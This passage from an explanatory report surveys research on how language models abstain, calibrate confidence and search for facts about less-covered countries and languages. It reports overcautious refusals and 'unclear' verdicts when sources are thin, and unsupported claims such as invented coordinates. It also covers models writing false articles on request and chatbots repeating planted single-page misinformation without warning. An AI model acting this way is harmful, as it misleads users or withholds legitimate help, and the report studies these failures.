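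A high abstention rate is useful only if the model abstains mostly on questions it would otherwise get wrong. Comparing Claude Opus 4.7 with its predecessor gives a rough estimate of how often it does. Per 100 questions, the newer model abstained on 21 more, and it gave 8.6 fewer right answers and 12.4 fewer wrong ones. If the two models have about the same knowledge, 59% of the extra abstentions prevented an error. Abstaining at random would have prevented one about 41% of the time, since that was the older model's error rate when it answered. By this estimate, the newer model chose when to abstain better than chance, but it still withheld many right answers.

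The caution was also uneven across languages. On a score that penalizes both errors and abstentions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 68.9 in French but 16.9 in Thai and 11.3 in Chinese. Abstention must explain part of the low Thai and Chinese scores, which Chen and colleagues present as evidence of uneven cultural coverage. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 51.0 in Thai and 43.9 in Chinese, and a new version is unlikely to have lost that much knowledge. If Claude Opus 4.7 had attempted every question in Chinese, Thai and Russian, its scores would imply about 276 wrong answers per run in those languages, but it gave only about 231 in all 11 languages combined.

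Chinese has a great deal of web text, so a lack of coverage doesn't explain well why the model is so cautious in Chinese. Post-training may have made the model more reluctant to answer in some languages. If so, a Thai user gets fewer answers than a French user for reasons that have little to do with what the model knows, and an agent that treats abstention as a sign of a blind spot would sometimes be wrong.

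Asking a model the same question repeatedly is another way to detect uncertainty. Chen and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers per question and calculated two scores. The first counts a question as right if any of the samples is right, and the second only if all of them are. The gap between the scores was wide, which they interpret as a sign of unstable knowledge. The first score can overstate what a model knows, because a model with a 10% chance of being right on each try has a 97% chance of being right at least once in 32. A user who sees only one answer cannot know whether it is one of the right ones. Disagreement among the samples could still serve as a warning, as it did for the legal questions about Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

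### Confidence in African languages

Grimbly measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in 16 African languages. The main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 multiple-choice questions per language, which professional translators adapted from an English exam. Most of the analysis covers seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Confidence was the probability a model assigned to the letter of its chosen option. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where accuracy was also half as high.

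This comparison doesn't separate the effect of language from the effect of question difficulty. Part of a high AUROC comes from telling easy questions from hard ones. A model may have high confidence on a simple sum, which it usually gets right, and low confidence on an obscure legal term, which it usually gets wrong. If nearly every question in Wolof is hard for the model, it has few easy ones to tell apart from the rest, and its AUROC will be lower than in English even if its confidence is equally reliable on questions of the same difficulty.

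Grimbly adjusted for difficulty in two ways. The first kept only the hardest English questions, with the cutoff set so that English accuracy matched the African level. The AUROC gap of 0.22 then almost disappeared, because confidence was also a poor guide to which of those English answers were correct. On the hardest tenth of English questions, the AUROC was only 0.54.

The second adjustment sorted the questions into ten difficulty groups by how often other models missed the English version. It compared English with the African languages within each group and averaged the results. Between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on which other models were used and how the groups were weighted.

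The two results are compatible. Models judge their answers in African languages about as badly as their answers to English questions that they find equally hard, but on the same mix of questions they judge their answers worse in African languages. The second result does not prove that the confidence signal itself is weaker, because accuracy was also lower in African languages at almost every level of difficulty. The groups with the largest differences in accuracy also had the largest differences in AUROC (correlation 0.86). Whatever the cause, someone who asks in Wolof gets less accurate answers and a less useful warning that they may be wrong.

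Held to their English error rates, the models could answer an average of 7.6% of the questions in the African languages (95% interval: 5.1% to 10.4%). They could have answered 50.8% if they had been more confident in every right answer than in every wrong one.

A hypothetical example shows where the higher figure comes from. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right in English and 35 of 100 in Hausa. Holding it to its English error rate allows three errors in every ten Hausa answers. With a perfect ranking, it would give its 35 right answers first and could then add 15 wrong ones before reaching that limit, so it would answer 50% of the questions. Lower accuracy therefore accounts for about half of the lost answers, and poor ranking for most of the rest.

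Grimbly rescaled the confidence scores with a separate correction for each model and language. This cut the ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the answered share stayed at 7.5% because the correction did not change the order of the answers by confidence. A developer who reported only the ECE would seem to have fixed the problem. In *RegioZH* (2026), a test of regional varieties of Chinese, rescaling similarly made the model GLM less overconfident, but the model still misread local words and misidentified regions. GLM was much harder to calibrate for some regions than for others, so calibration can vary even within one country.

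In the African languages, the confidence that models stated in words was less well calibrated than their internal probabilities, with an ECE of 0.56 compared with 0.43. In English the two were about equal. The AUROC of stated confidence was only 0.54. Feng and colleagues (2024), whose work Grimbly cites, found that in languages with little training text, models can state nearly the same confidence for every question, like the model that reported 84% for everything.

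Larger models didn't close the gap. Between the smallest and the largest Qwen2.5 model, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages, where guessing would give 25%. The AUROC gap was wider at 32 billion parameters than at 7 or 8 billion. These are small models by current standards, and a frontier model that answers most of the African-language questions correctly might also judge its own answers much better. This is plausible because Grimbly found that accuracy and AUROC rise together across models and languages.

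### Why translated questions do not test knowledge of Africa

AfriMMLU changes only the language of an English exam, so it measures almost nothing of what models know about Nigeria. A model's score on it, high or low, doesn't show whether the model is well calibrated or overconfident when asked in English about Nigerian land law or land registries.

Another of Grimbly's experiments supports this interpretation. Machine-translating the African-language questions into English raised accuracy by 9 percentage points and closed about a quarter of the gap that remained at equal difficulty. Since the questions were originally in English, a perfect translation would have restored the original wording and closed the whole gap. The remaining three-quarters must reflect meaning lost in translating the questions out of English or back into it. It can't reflect missing knowledge of Africa, because both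 versions ask about the same facts.

MSQA has the opposite problem, since a question about Thai customs is also in Thai. The mechanic who writes in his own language about his own town may be affected by both the language and the place, and neither study can show how the two effects combine. Researchers could separate them by recording confidence for English questions about many countries, then asking the same questions in each country's language. The World Bank questions would suit this well.

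Overconfidence does not always get worse in a less-resourced language. *Does System One Transfer?* (2026) tested the model Jev on Indonesian and on regional languages of Indonesia, with tasks such as sentiment labelling. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was lower for the regional languages on two of the three datasets, by 0.036 and 0.020, and the difference on the third was not significant. Jev's confidence fell roughly as much as its accuracy. However, withholding its least confident answers removed fewer errors per withheld answer in the regional languages than in Indonesian.

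The evidence for that last finding is the area under the curve that plots error rate against the share of items answered. That area also grows when a model makes more errors, so part of the increase may reflect lower accuracy rather than worse ranking of answers by confidence. The result still contradicts the expectation that a model will always be most overconfident where its knowledge is weakest. Labelling sentiment also differs from recalling a fee, because the text to be labelled is in the prompt and unfamiliar words in it may lower the model's confidence. A question about an obscure registry may contain no unfamiliar words.

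### Arctic questions with the right answer removed

A model that has learned the answer to a multiple-choice question should detect when that answer is missing from the options. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* to test abstention on 194 questions drawn from research papers about the Arctic. Each question had four answers and a fifth option, "I abstain from answering". One version of each question included the correct answer. In the other, the researchers replaced it with a fourth wrong answer, so the model should always have abstained. Eight models answered each version three times.

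The second and third columns of figures in this table follow approximately from the published rates:

| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Right, share of all questions | Right when it answered | Abstained, right answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 34% | 92% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 30% | 59% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 40% | 68% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 44% | 69% | 46.9% |
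| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 56% | 59% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 57% | 60% | 8.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 58% | 58% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 52% | 52% | 1.5% |

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the right answer is among the options. This standard is harsh because a model that can only guess should abstain even then. ChatGPT Astra looks overcautious by this standard, but it was right about 92% of the time when it answered. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol answered nearly everything and was right 58% of the time. If the two would be about equally accurate when answering every question, Astra's abstentions fell mostly on questions it would have missed. Claude Sonnet 5 declined almost half of the questions and was no more accurate on the rest than the Gemini models, which declined about 6%. Either it would be less accurate than the Gemini models across all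 the Arctic questions, or its abstentions did little to avoid errors.

Removing the right answer increased abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average. After correction for testing eight models, the increase was statistically significant for just two, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. If a model knew the answers to the questions it had answered correctly, it would abstain on all of them once the right option was gone, and its abstention rate would rise by the share of questions it had answered correctly. That would be a rise of about 34 points for Astra and 58 for Sol, but Astra's rate rose by 11 points and Sol's by 2.

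On most of the questions they had answered correctly, the models seem to have chosen another option when the right one was removed. They may have been picking the most plausible answer on the list all along. An agent faces a similar situation when an official website's menu of business types has no option that fits a motorcycle workshop. It should stop and ask, but a model that chooses the closest option will submit the form.

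The Arctic test has no matching questions about another region, so it cannot show whether models abstain more often, or more appropriately, because the subject is the Arctic. Language models generated and checked the questions, and no Arctic specialist reviewed them, so some options marked wrong may be defensible. The questions also concern scientific findings, which a model with broad training data might have learned even about places where few people live.

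### Abstention in current models

The best-known current test of abstention began with Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It had 6,000 difficult questions in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The prompt told models that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. The main score subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones and divides by the number of questions:

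$$100\times\frac{\text{right}-\text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

A model that declines to answer every question scores zero. Only three of the 36 models tested in 2025 scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 had one of the two highest accuracies, at 39%, but it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

Newer models do far better. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions most models could already answer, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. When Gemini 4 Argon did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer only 4% of the time and otherwise gave a partial answer or declined. Models can therefore learn to recognize gaps in their knowledge, at least on questions like these.

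A highly accurate model does not necessarily know when it is likely to be wrong. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September, the model had the highest accuracy the company had measured, at 67.2%, but it gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the questions it did not answer correctly. It attempted 93.4% of all the questions, whereas in the Arctic test it declined more than a third. The Arctic questions may be harder for it, or the explicit option to abstain may have led it to abstain more often. In either case, a model's abstention rate on one test does not reliably predict its behaviour on another.

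These general results also help explain why GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 differ on local culture. An earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20, so it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. On MSQA it answered 43% wrongly. It seems about as ready to guess about Thai or Russian customs as about everything else, as the theory of guessing would predict for a model whose training rewarded attempts.

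Artificial Analysis breaks its results down by subject and, for software, by programming language, but not by place. All the questions are in English, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. One example question in the grading instructions is about which Arkansas county contained a 79-acre farm in a 1963 court case. A model that can detect when it has forgotten such a detail about Arkansas may not detect when it has never learned the equivalent for Malawi. The company also runs a multilingual index that includes Swahili and Yoruba, but according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, that index scores only accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

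The rate of wrong answers among missed questions could thus be 4% overall but much higher for some regions, just as ECE was zero overall despite regional miscalibration in the example of the 1,000 questions. GPT-4 admitted ignorance more often about towns in poor countries when answering the travel requests from Bhagat and colleagues, which suggests that abstention can vary with place. Labelling the existing questions by country would be an easy first step towards measuring this in current models. A better test would ask the models matched questions about many countries, with the same instruction to abstain when unsure.

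### How people respond to confident wording

A well-calibrated answer helps only if the reader notices the doubt it expresses. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied how people respond to a model's wording. They recruited three groups of 45 bilingual participants, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Each participant saw 60 hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, half in English and half in their other language. Each question came with only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's…", and the participant chose either to rely on the model or to look up the answer.

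When the model's wording was strongly confident, participants relied on it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They were also more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers often hedge routinely, so a phrase such as "I think" may be less of a warning to them. An agent that translates its English warnings word for word into Japanese could therefore convey less doubt than the English does.

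Rathi and colleagues also had three models answer translated exam questions and add a phrase expressing how sure they were. GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of its strongly worded answers in English and 15% of those in Japanese. They multiplied these error rates by how often people relied on such answers, and estimate that people would rely on a wrong answer in 7.5% of strongly worded answers in English and 11.7% in Japanese. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures are 25% and 55%.

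These estimates combine two experiments. The error rates come from exam questions, while the reliance rates come from geography questions for which participants never saw an answer. Real readers might reject a confident answer that looks implausible. For example, a mechanic who has heard what his neighbour paid may notice a fee that is ten times too high. The estimates apply only to strongly worded answers, which models give more often in some languages than in others. GPT-4o used strong wording in 42% of its English answers and 80% of its Mandarin ones. All the models date from 2024, and the languages all have plenty of training text.

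Plain statements may be a greater concern than phrases such as "I'm certain". Rathi and colleagues note that models rarely express confidence unless a prompt asks them to, and that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones. The mechanic would most likely see a reply that states the fee without saying how certain the model is. The experiment did not test whether people check answers more carefully when a question is about a little-known place or their own town. If an agent paid the fee before showing it to him, he would have no chance to check it.

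## Whether searching the web closes the gap

An agent doesn't need to remember what it costs to register the mechanic's workshop if it can find the fee on the registry's page. Search does help in general, and in *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) it raised models' accuracy at checking factual claims by 27 to 42 percentage points. The gain can be much smaller for obscure local facts, and on the cultural questions in *MSQA* retrieval raised the score only from 21.1 to 25.9. Search may also help agents least in places with thin web coverage, where they need it most, because there are fewer pages to find.

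### Where a search can fail

Suppose the mechanic asks his agent for the fee. The agent has to decide to search, the registry must have published the fee, and a search engine must have indexed the page. The page must also be readable by software, show the current fee, and rank high enough for the agent to see it, and the agent must then use the figure. The chance of success is the product of the chances at these seven stages, so small disadvantages multiply. To use invented numbers, if the chance is 98% per stage for a well-covered country, the whole search succeeds 87% of the time, but at 90% per stage it succeeds only 48% of the time.

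Models differ widely in how often they search. In *CIVI*, the test on government information from the United States, Canada and Australia, Liu and colleagues let each model decide whether to search. Gemini 3 Flash searched on 13.5% of questions and DeepSeek V3.2 on 99.8%, yet Gemini was more accurate (62% against 51%). GPT-5.2 Chat's search rate was 62 percentage points higher on municipal questions than on federal ones, which makes sense if its memory of local rules is weaker.

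If the registry has never published its fee, or the search tool doesn't cover the page, better searching won't help. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, tested the effect of filling such a gap by adding Bavarian statutes to a collection of federal law. The search results improved, but the answers did not reliably get better. The essay scores of five models changed by only −0.8 to +1.8 points.

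A page can also be online without appearing in search results. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, published test pages on invented topics and questioned three chatbots about them 25 days later. None of the answers drew on the 15 pages that the researchers had put on new websites without submitting them to a search engine. Chatbots could miss a small registry's new website in the same way.

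An indexed page may still be hard to match to a query. If a fee schedule is uploaded as a scan, a search engine can find the words in it only if software first converts the image to text. A page in the local language may not match a query in English.

An agent can find the right page and still give an outdated answer, because some models rarely read past the snippets, the short extracts shown in search results. Given identical search results, the models in *Retrieved but Not Read* ranged from answering 2.6% of questions without opening a page to answering 76% that way. Of the answers that relied on snippets alone, 6.4% were out of date, compared with 1.3% of those that cited a page the model had opened. On sports, where facts change quickly, the figures for open models were 20.2% and 2.1%. The models chose when to open a page, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap.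 The mechanic's agent could likewise give last year's fee if it relied on an old snippet.

Foreign pages may crowd out local ones in search results. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about 1,901 news events in nine countries and put them to three search engines and four language models with search. For users who searched from their own country in its main language, the search engines returned news sources that were 41.3% domestic. The language models' domestic shares were 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. Countries with more websites registered under their national domain generally had higher domestic shares, and only Brazil and Argentina exceeded 50% in every system.

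Kerche and colleagues did not check whether the answers were right, and a foreign newspaper can report a Peruvian election correctly. The models they tested were also small or old, such as GPT-4o mini. Foreign sources are riskier when the question is about a fee, because a page from a neighboring country may be accurate, official and in the right language but give a figure that doesn't apply.

Liu and colleagues estimated the combined effect of these stages by giving the models the right page and examining their search records. They attribute 72.1% of all failures in *CIVI* to retrieval rather than to gaps in what the models know. Every question came from an existing government page, so the failures exclude cases in which nobody had published the answer.

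### Fact-checking across six regions

Mirza, Coelho and colleagues (2024), in *Global-Liar*, measured regional differences in accuracy before giving models any way to search. They collected 600 statements, 100 from each of six regions, half of them true and half false. The true statements came from prominent newspapers and the false ones from fact-checkers at the news agency AFP. Versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 labeled each statement "true", "false" or "unclear", and "unclear" counted as wrong.

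Among statements from before the models' training ended, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly judged 96% of those from North America and 64% of those from Africa. Across the four versions in the regional comparison, accuracy averaged 14 points higher for the "Global North" (North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific) than for the "Global South" (Africa, Latin America and the Middle East). GPT-4's June version did worse than its March version, mostly because it labelled more true statements "unclear".

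Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, reused the collection, replaced 48 articles and tested newer models in three set-ups. In the first, the model saw only the statement. In the second, it worked as an agent that could take up to 15 steps to look up Wikipedia pages. In the third, it received the article the statement came from. Each cell gives the percentage of correct verdicts for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, in that order.

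| Region | Statement only | Wikipedia agent | Article supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 75 / 97 / 96 | 52 / 74 / 93 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Europe | 76 / 92 / 87 | 33 / 69 / 87 | 99 / 98 / 99 |
| Asia-Pacific | 73 / 87 / 84 | 42 / 46 / 85 | 100 / 99 / 100 |
| Latin America | 60 / 82 / 83 | 25 / 40 / 82 | 97 / 98 / 97 |
| Middle East | 63 / 85 / 76 | 26 / 38 / 76 | 98 / 99 / 99 |
| Africa | 43 / 66 / 67 | 19 / 24 / 58 | 98 / 98 / 99 |
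| North–South gap, in points | 19 / 14 / 14 | 19 / 29 / 16 | 2 / 1 / 1 |

Supplying the article nearly eliminated the gap. This is a best case, because the article on a false statement was AFP's own fact-check, so the model mostly just had to repeat its verdict. With Wikipedia, the gap stayed the same for GPT-4o, widened slightly for Llama and doubled for Claude. Coelho and colleagues conclude that a general reference work helps little with region-specific claims. They also point out that two of the three agents did worse than random guessing.

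That comparison makes the agents look worse than they were. Once the models could search, GPT-4o answered "unclear" for 396 of the 600 statements, up from 184, and Claude for 285, up from 49. Outright errors, in which a model called a true statement false or the reverse, fell from 26 to 7 for GPT-4o and from 42 to 24 for Claude. When GPT-4o judged a statement true or false, it was right 97% of the time with search and 94% from memory.

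The regional gap also comes mostly from "unclear" verdicts. Claude's agent gave 87 fewer correct verdicts on Southern statements than on Northern ones. It made only 24 outright errors in all, so "unclear" verdicts must account for at least 63 of the 87. An "unclear" verdict is less harmful to the mechanic than a wrong fee, but it still doesn't get his workshop registered.

Searching also made Claude abandon at least 218 correct verdicts, since it judged 509 statements correctly from memory and only 291 as an agent. It probably doubted claims because they were missing from Wikipedia. A missing claim should count for less when a source has little about a place, since most true claims about that place will be missing too. An agent that could search the whole web might have found more, and models have improved since 2024.

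### False claims and the language of the search

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan et al., 2026) tested fact-checking with the open web. Its dataset, *GlobalLies*, contains 440 requests for articles that present a false claim as true. The first experiment changed the country or person in each request to create versions for 195 countries, then measured how often Llama 3.3-70B wrote the article. In English, the model complied with 65.6% of requests about the United States and 83.3% of those about Eswatini.

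Compliance was higher for countries with a lower Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, but the correlation was weak (−0.36). The trend line falls by about 5 points from the least to the most developed country, far less than the difference in compliance between Eswatini and the United States. These rates also depend on both a model's knowledge and its willingness, since it may write the article because it can't tell that the claim is false or because its safety training dealt mostly with American examples.

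In the second experiment, which bears more directly on search, Khan and colleagues added 400 true claims. A model turned each claim into a search query, received the five best results from sources not on a list of unreliable ones, and judged whether the claim was factual. Always answering "false" would have been right about 52% of the time.

| Claims about | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in a local language |
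|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | – |
| Nepal | 73% | 76% (Nepali) |
| Turkey | 69% | 67% (Turkish) |
| Cameroon | 68% | 65% (French) |
| Iran | 66% | 73% (Farsi) |
| Pakistan | 66% | 75% (Urdu) |
| Nigeria | 63% | 58% (Igbo) |
| Arab countries | 52% | 75% (Arabic) |

Checking claims about Arab countries in English worked no better than always answering "false", but checking them in Arabic worked almost as well as checking American claims in English. Each figure rests on roughly 100 claims, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the difference between English and Arabic is too large for that. An agent that searches only in English can miss evidence that is readily available in another language. Using a local language did not help with claims about Nigeria, probably because Igbo has little web text and much of the Nigerian press publishes in English.

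Checking claims against search results sharply reduced how many false articles Llama wrote. It also led Llama to refuse to write many true ones, which it had almost always written without the check. Khan and colleagues attribute these refusals to missing information for some languages and regions. Claude's agent became overcautious in the same way when Wikipedia had nothing to confirm a claim.

### Failure to find and failure to use

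When an agent goes wrong after a search, it may have missed the right document or misused it. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) separated these two errors in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* with a test called Cross-lingual BrowseComp-Plus. The test has 830 hard research questions in English and a fixed collection of documents that includes the evidence for each answer. The researchers had GPT-5.4 translate the evidence into 11 languages, using one language per question, and left the evidence for about a twelfth of the questions in English for comparison.

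The table compares the original English collection with the translated one, using the best of five search tools. "Evidence found" is the share of the supporting documents that an agent's searches returned at any point. All figures are percentages.

| Agent | Accuracy | Evidence found | Calibration error | Accuracy with the evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.9 → 11.9 | 42.9 → 24.0 | 34.6 → 42.6 | 90.4 → 77.6 |
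| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1 → 15.2 | 48.2 → 28.9 | 42.5 → 57.5 | 94.7 → 85.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 38.6 → 18.0 | 43.1 → 26.7 | 36.2 → 45.9 | 93.9 → 89.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7 → 42.3 | 72.8 → 53.8 | 11.9 → 19.4 | not tested |

Translation lowered every agent's accuracy by more than 20 points. When the agents had all the supporting documents, the loss shrank to 4.7 points for Qwen and 12.8 for the smallest model. Most of the loss therefore came from failing to find the evidence. A smaller part came from difficulty using documents in another language, which affected the better models less.

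Calibration also got worse. The agents found less evidence and were less accurate, but their stated confidence didn't fall enough to match. So an agent that doesn't find the registry's page may be too confident in the fee it reports.

Qwen's results show the same pattern when split by language. It answered 18.4% of questions correctly when the evidence was in one of seven well-resourced languages, such as French or Chinese, and 10.9% when it was in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba or Zulu. When Qwen was given the documents, it answered 89.7% and 87.3% correctly. How well-resourced a language is doesn't explain everything, since Qwen did as badly in Japanese as in Zulu (4.3%) and slightly better in Swahili than in Chinese. Each language had only about 70 questions.

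More searching helped, but the model needed many more searches to match its English score. At its lowest effort setting, GPT-OSS-20B made about two searches per question and got 4.9% right in the translated collection. At the highest setting, it made about 29 searches and got 15.2% right, the same as its score with two searches in the English collection. Lu and colleagues suggest that agents should learn to write queries in several languages.

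Like the translated African exam, this test varies the language but not the place. It also guarantees that the evidence exists, whereas the mechanic's agent may face the same language barrier and also find that nobody has written the page it needs.

### When only one page turns up

An agent can catch a wrong figure by checking other pages. If each page about a fee has a 20% chance of being wrong, an agent that relies on one page will be wrong 20% of the time. An agent that finds five such pages and follows the majority will be wrong at most 6% of the time, provided the pages err independently. Pages often copy one another, so the real benefit is smaller, and an agent that finds only one page gets no benefit. Ohio's company fee appears on state websites, law firms' pages and business guides, but the mechanic's fee may appear only on the website of an agency that hasn't updated it in years.

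Guerra and colleagues tested how chatbots handle a topic that only one web page covers. They invented 56 topics, published one page of false information on each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The page turned up in 31% of the answers, and 73% of the answers that used or cited it gave no warning about the source. Someone looking at ordinary search results would see that there was little else on the subject, but a written answer can hide this. The invented topics had no connection to a region. An honest but outdated page about a provincial office might mislead an agent just as easily, though nobody seems to have tested this.

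Gaps in reliable information can also affect answers about real events. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* examined why chatbots sometimes refer to Kremlin-linked disinformation websites. It found little evidence of deliberate manipulation and suggested that the cause was a shortage of credible pages on the subject. Even with 13 prompts chosen to provoke the problem, only 8% of the answers referred to such sites and 5% repeated disinformation, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

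### Where an official source exists

Retrieval works very well when the right figures are available. *Knowing When to Ask* (2024) connected two models to Data Commons, Google's collection of public statistics. About 99% of the statistical claims in their answers were accurate, but only 72% to 76% of the conclusions they drew from the figures were. The greater limitation was that only 24% to 29% of the test queries received an answer with figures from the collection.

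Those results aren't broken down by region, but the African questions from Afolabi and colleagues suggest how much a good dataset could help with thinly covered countries. Claude Opus 5 got only about a quarter of the statistical questions right from memory. The researchers' program had fetched every answer from the public databases of the World Bank and the Demographic and Health Surveys, so an agent that sent the same request to the same database would get the figure in the answer key, whether the country was Chad or Morocco.

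Afolabi and colleagues predict that retrieval from official tables would help more than further training, but they did not test it. The agent would still have to choose the right indicator, year and source, and official sources sometimes give different figures. These choices are much easier than remembering thousands of figures, and they are about equally hard for every country in the database. For national statistics, retrieval could therefore remove most of the error and most of the gap between countries. A provincial workshop fee is unlikely to be in an international database, so the mechanic's agent depends on his registry to publish a current schedule that software can find and read.

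## How agents perform in less-covered places and languages

Few studies directly compare how often agents succeed in different places. A good study would give an agent the same errand in dozens of countries and check whether the local office accepted the result in each. The main agent benchmarks instead vary the language of a website, use real cities without reporting results for each, or measure obstacles that may be more common in some countries than others. The claim that agents do worse in less-covered places is therefore partly inferred from factual tests, which show that models know less about those places.

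### How errors add up over a task

Suppose that registering the motorcycle workshop depends on six local facts: the right office, the fee, the payment method, the current form, the supporting documents and whether the trade needs a separate licence. If the agent must get all six right, small differences in accuracy on each fact become large differences in success:

$$0.95^6\approx 0.74 \qquad\qquad 0.80^6\approx 0.26$$

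An agent that gets each fact right 95% of the time completes a registration requiring six facts 74% of the time, while one with 80% accuracy completes it 26% of the time. A gap of 15 percentage points on single facts becomes a gap of 47 points in completed registrations. These accuracies are hypothetical and assume that the agent can search. In the test by Afolabi and colleagues, models without search got about half of the British and American official figures right. At that rate, an agent would get six such facts right less than 2% of the time, even in a well-covered country.

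The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so an agent that gets the fee wrong is no more likely to get the form wrong. Real errors probably cluster. An agent that finds the registry's own page may get all six facts from it, while an agent that opens another province's page may get most of them wrong. Clustering raises the success rate because the same number of errors falls on fewer applications. For example, suppose an agent gets each fact right 98% of the time for half of all offices and 62% of the time for the other half. Its average accuracy is still 80%, but it succeeds 47% of the time instead of 26%. If it always got either all six facts right or all six wrong, it would succeed 80% of the time.

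Checking and error messages also change the result. The table keeps the errors independent and shows how often the agent registers the workshop correctly.

| | 95% accuracy per fact | 80% accuracy per fact |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74% | 26% |
| The agent finds and fixes half of its errors | 86% | 53% |
| The website rejects errors on three of the six facts, and the agent fixes them | 86% | 51% |

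Both kinds of correction may work less well where web coverage is thin. An agent that finds only one page about a fee has no other source to check it against. If agents could fix half of their errors in the well-covered country and none in the other, the success rates would be 86% and 26%, a wider gap than with no checking. Whether an agent gets an error message depends on the office. An online form can reject an empty field, but a bank will accept a deposit of the wrong amount, and a clerk may take weeks to notice.

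### Tasks in six cities

*LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulation of Shanghai, Tokyo, Singapore, London, New York and Cape Town. The simulation uses Google's data on 1,376 real places and the routes between them. Agents used 31 tools in simulated apps for maps, local services, weather, news and messages. Of the 1,237 tasks, 1,088 took place in a world that did not change while the agent worked. The best of the nine models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, completed 27.8% of these.

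| Type of task | Average of nine models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging a meeting for several people | 30.8% | 43.8% |
| Finding a place that meets a request | 24.1% | 38.0% |
| Identifying a place from a street photograph | 23.5% | 37.1% |
| Working out whether a trip is feasible | 22.0% | 31.4% |
| Finding a place using regional context | 21.5% | 28.2% |
| Finding a place that is safe to visit | 12.9% | 19.8% |
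| Planning a trip of several days | 3.4% | 8.7% |

The result for trips of several days fits the arithmetic above, since one unsuitable stop makes the whole plan fail.

The tasks with regional context come closest to testing local knowledge. Zhou and colleagues took facts from the travel guide Wikivoyage and wrote each request so that the right answer depended on one of them. One user wanted an aquarium in Cape Town where visitors can scuba-dive in a tank. Another wanted a business in Singapore's Raffles Place district whose listed prices already included tax and service charges. DeepSeek V4 Flash found a clinic with such prices, but the branch was in Tanjong Pagar, which the model described as the "Raffles Place/CBD area". The mechanic's agent would make a similar mistake if it took the fee from a nearby municipality.

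On average, needing a regional fact made little difference. The fairest comparison is with ordinary requests to find a place, because both kinds of task end in a single choice, and the averages were 21.5% and 24.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception and fell from 26.9% to 12.3%. But facts from a travel guide to famous cities are well covered online, so this small difference is weak evidence of how agents would handle the rules of a provincial registry.

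The paper and its appendices give the number of tasks in each city (259 in Cape Town, the most) but no success rates by city. Zhou and colleagues could calculate these rates from their existing runs, but a simple comparison would be misleading because Cape Town had about a third of the multi-day trips and more than a third of the safety tasks, the two hardest types. Even if models did equally well on each type of task in every city, their average success rate would be about 18% in Cape Town and 23% in Tokyo. The simulation also gives agents the same kinds of data about every city, which removes much of the disadvantage that thin web coverage would cause.

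The low scores partly reflect strict marking. In one task, a user in Tokyo insisted on gluten-free food, and Claude Opus 5 recommended a hotel without confirming that it served any. That was a mistake, but the hotel in the answer key had no confirmed gluten-free food either. A user might therefore accept some of the answers counted as failures.

Unsupported claims were the most common cause of failure in the unchanging world, at 37.3%. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right venue for a meeting in Cape Town but did not look up its coordinates and gave them as zero latitude and zero longitude, a point in the Atlantic. Searches that did not match the request caused 20.4% of failures, and missing a check that would have ruled out the wrong candidate caused 16.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed causes for each failure and Claude Opus 5 chose the main one, although both were among the models tested. Three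 people then screened the results. The figures suggest that access to tools does not stop a model from making things up. They don't show how many of the unsupported claims came from weak knowledge of a place, since an agent can invent a building's coordinates even when its knowledge of the building is strong.

### When conditions change during the task

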